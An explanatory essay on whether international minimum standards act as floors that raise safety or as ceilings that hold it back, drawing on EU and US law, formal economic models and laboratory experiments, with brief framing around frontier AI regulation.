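# Do international minimum standards hold safety down or raise it? The evidence and what it means for frontier AI

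## What a minimum standard is and how it could hold safety down

An international minimum standard, also called a floor by lawyers and economists, is a level of protection that every party to an agreement must meet and may exceed. Governments have agreed on minimums for tobacco control, hazardous waste, seafarers' working conditions and many other matters. EU law, for example, guarantees workers four weeks of paid leave a year, and a country, or a union bargaining with employers, can add to that. *Minimum Harmonisation and Fundamental Rights* (Tecqmenne, 2020) discusses two court cases in which unions had negotiated extra days. Workers who had fallen ill during their holiday could not carry over the days above the four weeks, and the dispute concerned only those days.

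People disagree about whether international minimum standards make the world safer. Critics say that governments bargain the standard down to whatever the most reluctant country will accept, that industry helps write it, and that it then holds back countries that want to be stricter. Defenders point to minimums that governments kept raising for decades.

The disagreement now extends to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, which legislators often define by the computing power used to train them. A developer that delays a model for months of safety testing may lose customers and investment to one that does not, and a country with strict rules may fear that its AI companies will fall behind or move away. A common minimum would remove some of the disadvantage of being careful, but it would need the agreement of the developers and countries with the most to lose from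 it.

### The terms

A ceiling is a level that a party may not exceed, or in practice does not exceed, because of the common rule. In the holiday example, suppose that employers who used to give five weeks cut back to four because the law named four as the proper figure. The minimum would then work as a ceiling, even though the law still allowed a fifth week.

EU law calls the two possibilities minimum and maximum harmonisation. Much of that law consists of directives, which bind member states to a result but let each write the national law that achieves it. Under minimum harmonisation, member states may set higher standards than the directive, often because some already had them when it was drawn up, according to *European Union directives*, a guide on the EU's legal website, EUR-Lex. The four weeks of leave come from a directive of this kind. Under maximum, or full, harmonisation, countries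 may be neither laxer nor stricter than the directive. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, such as misleading advertisements, works this way. Counsel's *ECJ Judgment on Maximum Harmonization under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2009) reports a ruling that member states may not adopt more restrictive measures, even to protect consumers better.

Maximum harmonisation seems to be rare outside the EU. Beenakker (2018), in *The implementation of international law in the national legal order*, examined treaties on subjects from organised crime to labour conditions and found that most of them set minimum requirements and that none, apart from EU law, uses maximum harmonisation. The UN convention on organised crime, for example, expressly allows each party "more strict or severe measures". So when an international minimum does hold back a strict country, the cause is more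 likely to be trade law, a court ruling or competition than the wording of the minimum itself.

What counts as stricter depends on the purpose of the rule, and one text can be a minimum in one respect and a ceiling in another. Beenakker's example is an EU directive on firearms. A Slovak named Zeman, who was licensed to carry a gun for his own protection, applied for a European firearms pass, which would have let him travel with it. Slovakia refused because its law reserved the pass for hunters and target shooters. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice found the Slovak law compatible with the directive, which allowed member states to set stricter rules. But the directive also gave hunters and target shooters a right to travel with their weapons, and no member state could take that away.

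In the United States the corresponding term is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. *Federal Floors, Ceilings, and the Benefits of Federalism's Institutional Diversity* (Buzbee, 2008) distinguishes floor preemption, which removes only the laxer state rules, from ceiling preemption, which also removes the more protective ones. Air quality is the standard example of floor preemption. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* describes how federal air quality standards override any weaker state standard, while states such as California and Connecticut have set stricter ones.

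Capture happens when a regulated industry uses its influence to bend a rule toward its own interest. For example, taxi owners might fill the board that decides how many taxi licences a city issues, and the number never grows. A ratchet is a procedure or pressure that raises a standard over time and makes it hard to lower. A minimum wage has a ratchet if it rises every January and legislators can cut it only by passing a new act.

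### Three charges and a rival claim

Critics of international minimums tend to run three charges together. They describe different mechanisms, and a cure for one may leave the others untouched.

Critics charge that the least willing party sets the level of a minimum standard, because a treaty binds only the governments that accept it, while a legislature can outvote a minority. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that governments therefore choose the rules they will later have to obey, and can make sure of obeying them by setting the standard low. He notes that this is commonly called the "slowest boat" phenomenon. Beenakker likewise describes a treaty minimum as the lowest common denominator that the parties could agree on, meaning a level no higher than the least willing necessary party would accept.

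A necessary party is a state or firm whose consent the others need, either to make the agreement or to make it work. A shipping treaty needs the consent of a country that registers a third of the world's tankers, but not that of a landlocked country with no ships. Governments also don't always wait for the slowest state before they set a rule. Raustiala notes that some rules are set relatively high and that states put off accepting them until they can comply. His example is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which member governments choose when to accept.

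Industry influence could distort the content of a standard as well as its strictness, even if every government wanted a demanding one. Companies usually know more about their own processes than officials do, and officials may depend on them for technical advice. A large firm may favour a strict rule that it already meets and its smaller rivals cannot afford, or a rule that requires a lot of paperwork without reducing the hazard.

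The remaining charge is that a common rule can hold back the countries with the strictest rules, which it is supposed to leave alone. Sometimes the law bars them from going further, as with maximum harmonisation and ceiling preemption. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, calls ceiling preemption a "unitary federal choice" because it gives the whole decision to one institution and shuts out the states and courts that might later correct a poor or outdated rule. He expects rules to need correcting for reasons that include capture, inertia and stale information. Supporters of ceilings reply that the purpose is certainty, because a manufacturer can plan around one rule. Trade law can also turn a minimum into a ceiling. Fontanelli argues that under two World Trade Organization agreements, international standards serve as a ceiling on protection, contrary to their original spirit.

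Even where countries are legally free to exceed a minimum standard, strict ones may come under pressure to relax their rules. Holzinger and Knill (2004) describe how this could happen in environmental policy, with governments lowering standards to attract foreign investment and domestic companies threatening to leave unless the rules ease. But this pressure also exists without a common standard, and is one of the main reasons for wanting one. Critics would have to show that the minimum makes the pressure worse, perhaps by giving companies an agreed figure to cite whenever a government proposes stricter rules.

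One response to these charges is that a minimum, once agreed, tends to rise. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, published by the American climate policy organisation C2ES, argues that international regimes (the rules and institutions that states build around a common problem) rarely start out complete and generally grow broader and deeper as the parties gain confidence in one another. If that is right, the initial level matters less than having a forum in which governments can raise it. This claim is compatible with all three charges. Governments could bargain a minimum down in its first year and raise it in its tenth, and the same standard could improve safety among the laggards while holding back the leaders.

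### What countries would have done otherwise

The test of a minimum standard is how much it changes what countries would have done without it. A low standard can achieve something by bringing several countries up from nothing, while a demanding-looking one that copies existing practice does not. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) call this change the depth of an agreement. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, they suggest using either the state of affairs when governments signed or a projection of the earlier trend, though they concede that both are crude.

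Likewise, a minimum acts as a ceiling only if it causes countries above it to lower their standards or stop raising them. If a strict country relaxes its rules for its own reasons, such as a recession or a change of government, that isn't evidence either way. A halt in raising standards is harder to detect, because the only sign may be that a country didn't pass a law it otherwise would have.

Compliance figures cannot replace this test. Raustiala distinguishes compliance, which is whether behaviour conforms to a rule, from effectiveness, which is how far the rule changes behaviour in the desired way. For most of the history of the international whaling treaties, governments set the total catch at roughly what the whaling industry wanted. The quotas changed almost nothing, and compliance was nearly perfect, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data.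 In the 1990s, former Soviet states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed and their factories were polluting less.

A rule can also work while most people break it. Drivers routinely exceed speed limits, but Raustiala argues that the limits still slow them down. Montana provided a rough check when it replaced its numerical daytime limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. Speed limits are mainly meant to restrain the fastest drivers, and in the first months after the change, the share of motorists travelling above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent. Most of them were from out of state.

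Downs and his co-authors argue that a high rate of compliance with treaties may show only that governments agreed to very little. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement, and who had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She doesn't consider that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, much as states may choose treaties that are easy to keep.

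A model in the same article shows why they might. Two countries have tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by returning to high tariffs for a time. With the payoffs Downs and colleagues assume, a punishment lasting two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so punishments must last longer. Even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Governments unwilling to punish one another would settle for shallow treaties and comply with them.

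The historical evidence in the article mostly fits its argument. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, and the second allowed each side's total weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. In trade and European integration, where commitments did deepen, enforcement grew along with them. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they made large cuts with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties look deeper than they were, because they are judged against the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. That may be so, but it also shows how much judgements of a treaty's depth can depend on the choice of baseline.

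### What evidence would support each claim

To show that the least willing party set the level of a standard, a researcher needs the record of the negotiation. The evidence would be that there were higher proposals, that the other parties needed the reluctant party, and that the final level was close to what that party was already doing. The claim would be weaker if the final level was well above that party's earlier practice, or if every delegation had wanted a low level from the start.

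Industry influence is harder to establish, because officials may have reached the companies' view on their own. A text that matches what companies wanted is therefore weak evidence of influence. The evidence is much stronger if the draft changed after companies lobbied, and the change went against the earlier position of the officials or scientists in charge of it.

Evidence that a minimum standard acts as a ceiling would show strict countries loosening their rules, or tightening them more slowly, after the minimum takes effect, while similar countries outside the agreement do not. Raustiala calls such situations natural experiments and warns that they are rare. More often, analysts have to make a reasoned guess about what would have happened without the minimum. A ruling that strikes down a stricter national law is more direct evidence, but rulings don't cover governments that abandoned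 stricter rules before anyone took them to court.

A series of ever stricter versions also isn't enough to show that a minimum drives standards up. Governments may write each version to match what their industries have already achieved, in which case behaviour would have changed anyway. In 1996 Downs and colleagues raised a similar doubt about the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They observed that most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and cited economists who thought the treaty had merely codified reductions that polluters were ready to make. Defenders of minimums therefore have to find countries that had no plans of their own to change, and show that they changed after the minimum went up.

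## What formal models predict about common minimums

Economists and political scientists have turned several of these claims into formal models, in which governments or firms with specified aims choose how strict to be. These models help identify which assumptions a conclusion needs, but they are not evidence of what any real government did. Models of common minimums lead to opposite conclusions from similar-looking assumptions.

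### The least willing party

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal gave the "slowest boat" idea its best-known academic form, the law of the least ambitious programme, in a 1980 book on how governments manage fish stocks in the north-east Atlantic. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) sets out the law's three assumptions: a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, states judge each proposal by the consequences they expect from it, and they care only about their own gains and losses, not their rivals'. It follows, in Underdal's words, that "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

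He attached the condition that the parties consider the measure on its own merits. Underdal accepted that a reluctant government sometimes gives way when others persuade it, pay it or put pressure on it. In 1998 he added that only pivotal states, meaning necessary parties, have a veto in practice. Even a superpower may not be pivotal, as when the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force although the United States had repudiated it.

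Under the law, the common level can be higher than what the reluctant party already does, because that party may accept a stricter standard if the others are bound by it too.

Hovi and Sprinz think the law applies less widely than much of the literature assumes. It fits best when governments are writing a new rule and each will set its own policy if the talks fail. An existing rule usually stays in force when talks fail, so a unanimity requirement favours governments that want to keep it. At the EU's treaty conference of 1996–97, Britain proposed limiting what governments owed for breaking EU law. The proposal came nowhere near unanimous support, so the stronger rule survived. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, requires a two-thirds majority to place a species under a complete trade ban and another to lift it, so just over a third of the votes can keep a ban in place. A strict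 minimum should likewise be hard to weaken after governments have adopted it. It will also be hard to raise, since the least willing party can still veto any increase.

The order of voting can also matter. Suppose an ambitious government and a reluctant one are considering a strict minimum and a weak one, and both prefer either minimum to no agreement. If they vote on the strict one first, the reluctant government can safely veto it, because the ambitious one will then accept the weak one. If they vote on the weak one first, the ambitious government can safely veto it, because the reluctant one will then accept the strict one.

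Still, the assumption of unanimity is often realistic. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental regimes in which the written rules called for unanimity or consensus in 47 percent of cases, but governments used one or the other in practice in 79 percent.

### Five countries

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of rule matters. Five countries regulate the same hazard on a strictness scale from 0 to 10. Acting alone, they choose 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Each would accept a stricter standard if the other four matched it, because its firms would then lose no business to theirs. The strictest standards they would accept on that condition are 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10, respectively.

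By Underdal's law, a minimum that needs everyone's consent will be 4, the most that the first country will accept. Only the first country has to change, and it doubles its strictness. If the agreement instead requires everyone to be at exactly 4, three countries have to loosen their rules, though a real government at 9 would presumably refuse. The other four could also agree on a minimum of 6 without the first country, since 6 is the most that the second will accept.

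| Arrangement | Strictness in the five countries | Average | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 5.4 | 2 |
| Minimum of 4, all five join | 4, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Uniform rule at 4, all five join | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Minimum of 6, first country stays out | 2, 6, 6, 7, 9 | 6.0 | 2 |

Whether to leave the first country out depends on how the hazard works. If countries of similar size discharge waste into the same sea, the damage depends on the total, so the average is the better guide and the minimum of 6 is best. But if the hazard is a dangerous virus in government laboratories, one escape could start an epidemic everywhere, and most of the danger may lie in the laxest country. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. The minimum of 4 is better here because the minimum of 6 does nothing about that country. Judged by the weakest country, the uniform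 rule does as well as the minimum of 4, but it loses the extra protection in three other countries.

The results also depend on how the countries respond. The minimum of 4 adds only two points of strictness in total, all in the first country. If the three strictest countries relaxed their rules by more than two points between them, the average would be lower than with no agreement. The case for leaving out the first country is also fragile, because the second country might accept only 5 if it had to compete with an outsider at 2. The average would then be 5.6, which is lower than under the minimum that everybody joined.

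Holzinger and Knill assume that countries compromise on a starting level at the mean of existing national levels. A uniform rule at the mean leaves the average unchanged because the rises and falls cancel out, whereas a minimum there raises it. In the example, a minimum of 5.4 would lift the average to about 6.4. But the first country will not go above 4, so the others would have to pay it, pressure it or outvote it.

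### Starting small or admitting everyone

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom later recommended something close to leaving out the most reluctant country. In their 1996 tariff model, weak enforcement led to shallow agreements. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they argued that an agreement that begins with a few committed states will tend to become deeper than one that begins with many.

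Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the reasoning with eleven states that share a body of water. State 1 wants the least pollution and state 11 the most. The members vote on a single limit for everyone, and majority voting produces the limit that the median member prefers. If all eleven join, that is state 6's preferred limit. If only the first five join, it is state 3's, which is much stricter. The group can then admit others once they are willing to accept strict limits.

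Gilligan argues that the trade-off comes entirely from the single limit. That limit also allowed states 1 and 2, which wanted less pollution than state 3, to pollute more than before and still comply. Many treaties don't set a single limit. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set a different emission level for each member with a target. EU members, however, often adopt one policy. The common external tariff obliged some of them to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated in the Chicken War.

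In Gilligan's own model, each state gets a separate limit. One state proposes a treaty, and if any invited state rejects it, bargaining continues, possibly with a different proposer. Members punish cheating by temporarily returning to their old levels. In his five-state example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five cuts the total to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts only to 1.34, the proposer to about 0.51, and the other three to 0.11 each. If the four cleaner states could commit to excluding the fifth, the total would be about 3.5, because the fifth would still emit 2 and the three that did not propose the treaty would cut only to 0.33 each.

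So the cleaner states do more when the dirty one is inside, because they are willing to do more in exchange for its reduction. Its presence doesn't make them laxer either, because it wants a high limit for itself but has no reason to want high limits for the others. By this reasoning, inviting a laggard doesn't weaken the agreement so long as the laggard gets an easier target.

Two of the model's assumptions matter when applying it to minimum standards. First, it assumes that a refusal blocks the whole treaty and prolongs the talks. The fifth state in the example joins for that reason, though it would be better off outside, enjoying the cleaner water while doing nothing. Gilligan concedes that this is a limitation, since real treaties usually come into force without every relevant state. Second, the model leaves out competition between the states' industries, so a state suffers from its neighbour's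 pollution but does not lose factories to the neighbour. Where factories can move, the strict members may insist on a common level because a lax member harms them commercially, and the trade-off could return.

An ordinary minimum standard is also a weaker deal than Gilligan's treaty, in which the cleaner states commit to deep cuts in return for a smaller cut by the reluctant state. Under a minimum, anything the strict countries do beyond the common level is voluntary, and they could withdraw it later. A treaty with different obligations for different groups of countries would be closer to his model but more complex. Thompson and Verdier model a similar choice in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. Offering every state the same agreement wastes incentives, because compliance costs differ between states, but making a separate bargain with each one multiplies the cost of negotiating.

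Other models favour modest beginnings for a different reason. In *Modesty May Pay*, Finus and Maus find that letting countries agree on modest pollution cuts instead of ambitious ones can bring in more participants and make the treaty more successful, although it still falls short of the ideal outcome. But *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* describes a trade-off in which narrow, deep agreements last and broad, shallow ones are short-lived. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov expect a trade-off between breadth and depth in initial trade agreements among groups of states but not in follow-up ones.

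### A minimum tax and a uniform tax

Kanbur and Keen's *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (1993) compares a minimum tax rate with a uniform one. It models two countries of different size whose residents can shop across the border. The smaller country sets a lower rate than the larger one because it loses little revenue on its few domestic customers and can attract many foreign ones. In the model, the smaller country loses if both adopt any single rate between the two they would otherwise choose, but both countries gain from any minimum rate in that range.

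A simple example shows why. Suppose the large country has 100 shoppers and the small one has 25, each group spread evenly between the border and the far edge of its country. Everyone buys one item, and a trip to the border from the far edge costs 12. Each government wants to raise as much revenue as it can. Without an agreement, the large country taxes the item at 9 and the small one at 6, and the quarter of the large country's shoppers who live closest to the border save money by crossing. The large country collects 675 and the small one 300.

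If both countries must charge exactly 8, nobody has a reason to cross the border. The large country collects 800, but the small one gets only 200. If 8 is instead a minimum, the small country raises its rate to 8, and the large country, which now risks losing fewer shoppers, raises its own to 10. A sixth of its shoppers still cross. The large country collects about 833 and the small one about 333, so both collect more than they did without an agreement or under the uniform rate.

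In the tax model, the country above the minimum raises its rate, although nothing obliges it to. In the five-country example, the strict countries stayed where they were, and critics of minimums fear that such countries will loosen their standards. The tax model gives a different result because the large country had been keeping its rate down to compete with its neighbour. A safety minimum should have the same effect only where competition from laxer countries was holding the stricter ones back.

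Later work supports the result in some settings and overturns it in others. Hebous and Keen studied a minimum tax on corporate profits and concluded that a sizeable range of rates would plausibly benefit low-tax countries as well as high-tax ones. But *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices* (Yaşar 2025) changes one feature of the original model, letting prices before tax differ between the two countries. With that change, several outcomes are possible, a uniform rate can benefit the small country, and a minimum can reduce a country's revenue. In *Who benefits from partial tax coordination* (Han 2013), governments compete with infrastructure as well as tax rates, and a minimum within a group of countries can leave both its high-tax and its low-tax members worse off. Even the working-paper version of *Jeux Sans Frontieres* warns that the best response to freer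 cross-border trade may be to do nothing.

A minimum tax may also limit the tax policies of countries that comply with it. According to *Evaluating Tax Harmonization*, enforcing one may require rules against special treatment, such as lower taxes for businesses in depressed regions, because such exceptions could weaken the minimum.

### How firms respond to a minimum quality

Economists have asked the same question about minimum quality standards for companies, which work much as international minimums do for countries. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models two firms that first choose the quality of their product and then set prices. Buyers all prefer higher quality but differ in what they will pay for it. Without a minimum standard, the firms choose very different qualities, because similar products would force them into a price war.

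A minimum slightly above the weaker firm's quality forces that firm to improve, which narrows the gap between it and the better firm. The better firm then raises its own quality to restore part of the gap. Because the gap is still smaller than before, the firms compete harder on price, more people buy, and buyers get better products for their money. The better firm earns less than before. This is the most favourable result for defenders of minimums, because the standard improves even products that already exceeded it.

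This result does not hold when there is a third firm. Carlo Scarpa, in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms* (1998), found that in a market with three firms a mild minimum lowers the highest quality on offer. The middle firm cannot move away from the firm below without moving closer to the firm above, and the leader's best choice depends on where the middle firm ends up. Neither paper alone is a sound basis for policy, because two similar models with different numbers of firms give opposite answers on whether a minimum raises the leader's quality.

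In the models of Ronnen and Scarpa, the standard is already in place when firms choose their quality, but real companies usually know that a rule is coming. In *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (2000), Stefan Lutz, Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell let the higher-quality firm commit to a quality level before the regulator sets the minimum. A high minimum would hurt that firm by bringing its rival's quality closer to its own. The firm therefore keeps its own quality lower to get a weaker standard, which the regulator sets because it takes the firm's quality as given. Society is worse off than if the regulator had moved first.

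If companies behave like this, part of the damage comes before the standard takes effect. A researcher who compared the leader's quality just before and just after that date would find no fall, because the firm had already adjusted. The better baseline would be the leader's quality before anyone expected a standard.

### Products, processes and the California effect

The models of competition between countries make different predictions for product standards, which concern the thing sold, and process standards, which concern how people make it. Limits on a car's exhaust are a product standard, and limits on a steel mill's smoke are a process standard. Holzinger and Knill attribute the difference to which imports a country can keep out. It may be able to keep out a car that fails its exhaust test, on health or environmental grounds, but it generally cannot keep out steel just because the foreign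 mill had no filters. A country that requires filters therefore raises its own mills' costs and leaves foreign mills free to undercut them in its market, so its government may relax the rule to protect its mills.

This downward pressure is usually called the Delaware effect. An American company can get its charter, the legal document that creates it, in any state and do business in all the others. States earn revenue from chartering, so they competed by relaxing their requirements, and Delaware won with rules that managers like. Vogel and Kagan (2002) write in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* that "Delaware's floor became a ceiling for other states" in this competition.

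Some economists doubt that a common minimum is the right solution. In *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions*, Bagwell and Staiger (2001) model countries that affect one another only through trade. Before any negotiations, each government sets labour and environmental rules that serve its own aims efficiently, and the only inefficiency is that countries import too little from one another. Once they agree to cut tariffs, each is tempted to loosen its domestic rules to win back some of the protection it gave up.

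As a remedy, Bagwell and Staiger propose securing the market access that countries promised each other. Under world trade rules, a government can complain when a partner's later policy change undoes what the partner conceded, even if the change broke no explicit rule. They admit that such complaints are hard to use. Of more than 250 proceedings between 1947 and 1995, only 14 were of this kind, and none explicitly involved labour or environmental standards. Their argument also leaves out shared hazards, such as cross-border pollution, which give one country a direct interest in another's rules.

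With product standards, the pressure can push them up instead. Vogel called this the California effect, after the state whose car emission limits most other American states soon followed. Companies that want to sell in a large, strict market have to meet its rules. Once they have adapted their product, they would rather make one version than two, so they benefit if their home government adopts the same standard. A strict rule at home may also give them an advantage over domestic rivals that never adapted. The savings are especially large for carmakers because licensing each model is expensive. These companies may side with environmental groups that could not win alone.

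Vogel and Kagan discuss two conditions for the effect, taken from the political scientist Miles Kahler. First, the countries with the biggest markets must prefer strict rules. They often do for consumer safety and the environment, but in finance, for example, rich countries may prefer lax rules and export those instead. Second, the cost of making the stricter product must be smaller than the saving from having one standard. Staiger and Sykes show in *International Trade and Domestic Regulation* that once trade agreements restrict tariffs, large importing countries may have a reason to set product standards that are too strict, because foreign exporters lower their prices and so bear part of the cost.

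Holzinger and Knill predict that a common minimum stops downward competition over process standards, because no country may go below it. For product standards, they predict that it can end upward competition. Under the kind of minimum they have in mind, a country may still impose stricter rules on its own manufacturers, but it may no longer turn away foreign goods that meet the common level. Foreign companies then have no reason to adapt, and other governments have no reason to follow. The strict country's own firms bear the extra cost, and the country eventually lowers its standard to the minimum. The minimum then has the same effect as a uniform rule. If this happened to the five countries, a minimum of 4 would lower their average from 5.8 to 4.0.

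The timing of negotiations also matters. If countries compete on process standards for some years before they negotiate, the mean will already have fallen, so a minimum set at the mean will be lower than it would have been at the start. For product standards, an early minimum is worse than a later one, because it fixes the level before competition has had time to raise it.

Holzinger and Knill's own examples fit only partly. For over twenty years, European countries could set car emission limits stricter than the common ones but had to admit cars that met the common limits. Only Germany set stricter limits, briefly in the 1980s. Yet Germany also kept stricter rules on lead in petrol and on large power and heating plants, even though the plant rules were a process standard, which competition should have weakened. Holzinger and Knill suggest that a country might manage this if its consumers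 will pay more for cleaner goods, or if its government has voters who want strict rules and subsidizes the industries that bear the cost.

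## Laboratory experiments on agreed minimums

Most of these models assume that each government or firm works out its best move and makes it. Real people are often more generous and more resentful than this, so economists have tested some of the same ideas by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the problem. In a laboratory, a researcher can change one rule, such as whether a minimum is binding, and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with a treaty.

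### The public-goods game

Most of the experiments use a public-goods game, in which players decide how much of their own money to put into a project that benefits everyone. In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024), four players each start a round with 100 units, and every unit a player contributes pays half a unit to each of the four. They all finish with 100 if nobody contributes and with 200 if everybody contributes everything. But if three contribute everything and the fourth keeps her money, she finishes with 250 and the others with 150.

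A player who contributes one unit gets only half of it back, so someone who cares only about her own money will contribute nothing, whatever the others do. In practice people tend to contribute part of their money at first and less in later rounds. The players in this experiment contributed 46 units on average in the first round and 11 in the fifth.

A common minimum changes the incentive. Suppose each of the four players proposes a minimum and the lowest proposal binds them all. If the player with the lowest proposal raises it by one unit, she pays one unit more but gets two back, because the other three also pay more. She should keep raising it until it is no longer the lowest. The others risk nothing by proposing a high minimum, since only the lowest proposal takes effect. In theory, then, everyone should propose the level that is best for the group.

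### Three ways to negotiate

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested this prediction on 500 participants in Munich. They put players in groups of four, in which the richest had 200 units and the poorest 80. Each unit contributed to the common project returned 0.4 units to two players, 0.6 to a third and 0.8 to the fourth. The group did best if contributions totalled 300. In each round, players chose whether to join the negotiations, and those who joined exchanged proposals for three minutes. Then everyone decided how much to contribute. Players who had stayed out could contribute whatever they liked.

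Some groups negotiated individual pledges, in which each player decided her own contribution, as governments do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Others negotiated a complex common commitment, which set a separate contribution for each player and took effect only if everyone in the group accepted the full set. Schmidt and Ockenfels liken this to the Kyoto negotiations. The remaining groups negotiated a uniform minimum, in which the lowest proposal became the minimum for everyone who had joined. Under all three arrangements, players could contribute more than they had promised.

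The table gives average contributions as a percentage of the best level for the group, including the contributions of players who stayed out.

| What the group negotiated | Binding agreement | Non-binding agreement | Binding agreement, equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pledges | 45 | 34 | 41 |
| Complex common commitment | 48 | 34 | 58 |
| Uniform minimum | 83 | 52 | 57 |

Schmidt and Ockenfels trace the advantage of the uniform minimum to two effects. First, players promised more when their promise also bound the others. Those who joined the negotiations committed to 89 percent of the best level on average, against 48 percent under individual pledges. Second, a uniform minimum always produced an agreement, because some proposal is always the lowest. Groups that negotiated a complex commitment reached agreement only 43 percent of the time, though those that agreed committed to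 87 percent of the best level. Groups negotiating a complex commitment had many workable sets of figures to choose from, each favouring somebody, and none stood out. When all four players had the same stakes, an equal split was the natural choice, and the complex commitment did as well as the minimum.

Players could also have stayed out of the uniform minimum and benefited from the contributions of those who joined, but few did. About 82 percent joined the negotiations, almost the same share as for individual pledges.

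This experiment is a weak test of the claim that the least willing party holds a minimum down. When all four players took part, two would have earned most from a minimum of 85 units and the other two from 75. Since 75 was also best for the group, the lowest preferred minimum was the ideal one. The groups could fail through distrust or confusion, but hardly through conflict over how strict the minimum should be. Schmidt and Ockenfels accept that in real climate talks some countries will always oppose an ambitious policy, and that including them under a lowest-proposal rule would defeat the purpose. Like Downs and his co-authors, they suggest starting with a smaller group, such as a few of the largest economies.

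### When one party wants less

Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, describe an earlier experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm in which a common minimum applied to all players and nobody could leave. The minimum rose over time and approached the best level in about 60 percent of the groups, but stayed low throughout in the other 40 percent. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that it may have stayed low because participation was compulsory, since an unwilling player whom the others cannot exclude can hold everyone to a very low level.

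Their own experiment had delegates with conflicting interests. They worked with Model United Nations clubs at six universities in Germany and Switzerland. At each university, two committees of ten delegates, each representing a country or the European Union, spent a day negotiating cuts in carbon emissions. One committee agreed on a common goal, and each delegation then pledged its own cut. The other negotiated a single carbon price for everyone who voted for the resolution. A resolution needed five votes and did not bind delegations that voted against it.

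The carbon-price committees cut emissions by about 20 percent on average from 2030 to 2050, and the pledge committees by about 5 percent. With only six pairs of committees, that difference could be due to chance, though the difference for 2050 alone was statistically significant. In the carbon-price committees, 93 percent of delegations voted for the carbon price, compared with 80 percent support in the pledge committees.

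The other delegations won part of that support by accepting a lower price. The delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia worried that a high price elsewhere would reduce demand for their oil and gas, so they offered their votes in return for a lower one, and the others often agreed. Hofmann and colleagues, who watched the talks, think the rest would probably have agreed on substantially higher prices, especially for 2030, if such countries had stayed out. Underdal's law would not have predicted this concession, since five willing delegations could have passed a resolution without Russia or Saudi Arabia. The majority seems to have accepted a lower price because it valued broad membership.

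The delegations for the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia made larger cuts under individual pledges than under the common price. The scoring exaggerates how far the common price acted as a ceiling. Some delegates, including those for the EU and Japan, said they would go beyond it, but the researchers did not count the extra cuts.

### Binding and non-binding minimums

Under the Paris Agreement's ratchet, governments must make each new climate target more ambitious than the last. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar rule on players, some of whom also agreed on a common minimum. Groups of four identical players made five contributions in a row, and repeated this sequence five times. Under the ratchet, no player could contribute less than she had the time before in the same sequence. The paper scored the results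 so that 0 percent was what purely selfish players would contribute and 100 percent was the best level for the group.

The ratchet on its own lowered players' overall score to 24.5 percent, from about 38 percent without it. Players who knew they could not later reduce their contributions started cautiously, with first contributions 34 percentage points below those of players with no ratchet. They had overtaken the others by the fifth contribution, but too late to make up the loss. In a 2024 experiment, Gallier and colleagues also found that a ratchet led to a cautious start and no overall gain. Splitting each round's decision into five smaller ones almost doubled contributions, with or without a ratchet. Players could risk a little, see what the others did, and then risk more.

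Alt and colleagues then added a minimum for the first contribution. Before each sequence, every player proposed one, and the lowest proposal was adopted. The minimum was binding in some groups. In others, the instructions told players that they should contribute at least that much but could decide how far to follow the suggestion. Groups with a binding minimum scored 49.3 percent, twice as much as groups with the ratchet alone. Groups with a non-binding minimum scored about 34 percent, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the ratchet alone, though with only 18 such groups the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Groups with a binding minimum also scored 11 points higher than groups with no rules at all, but that difference was only weakly significant.

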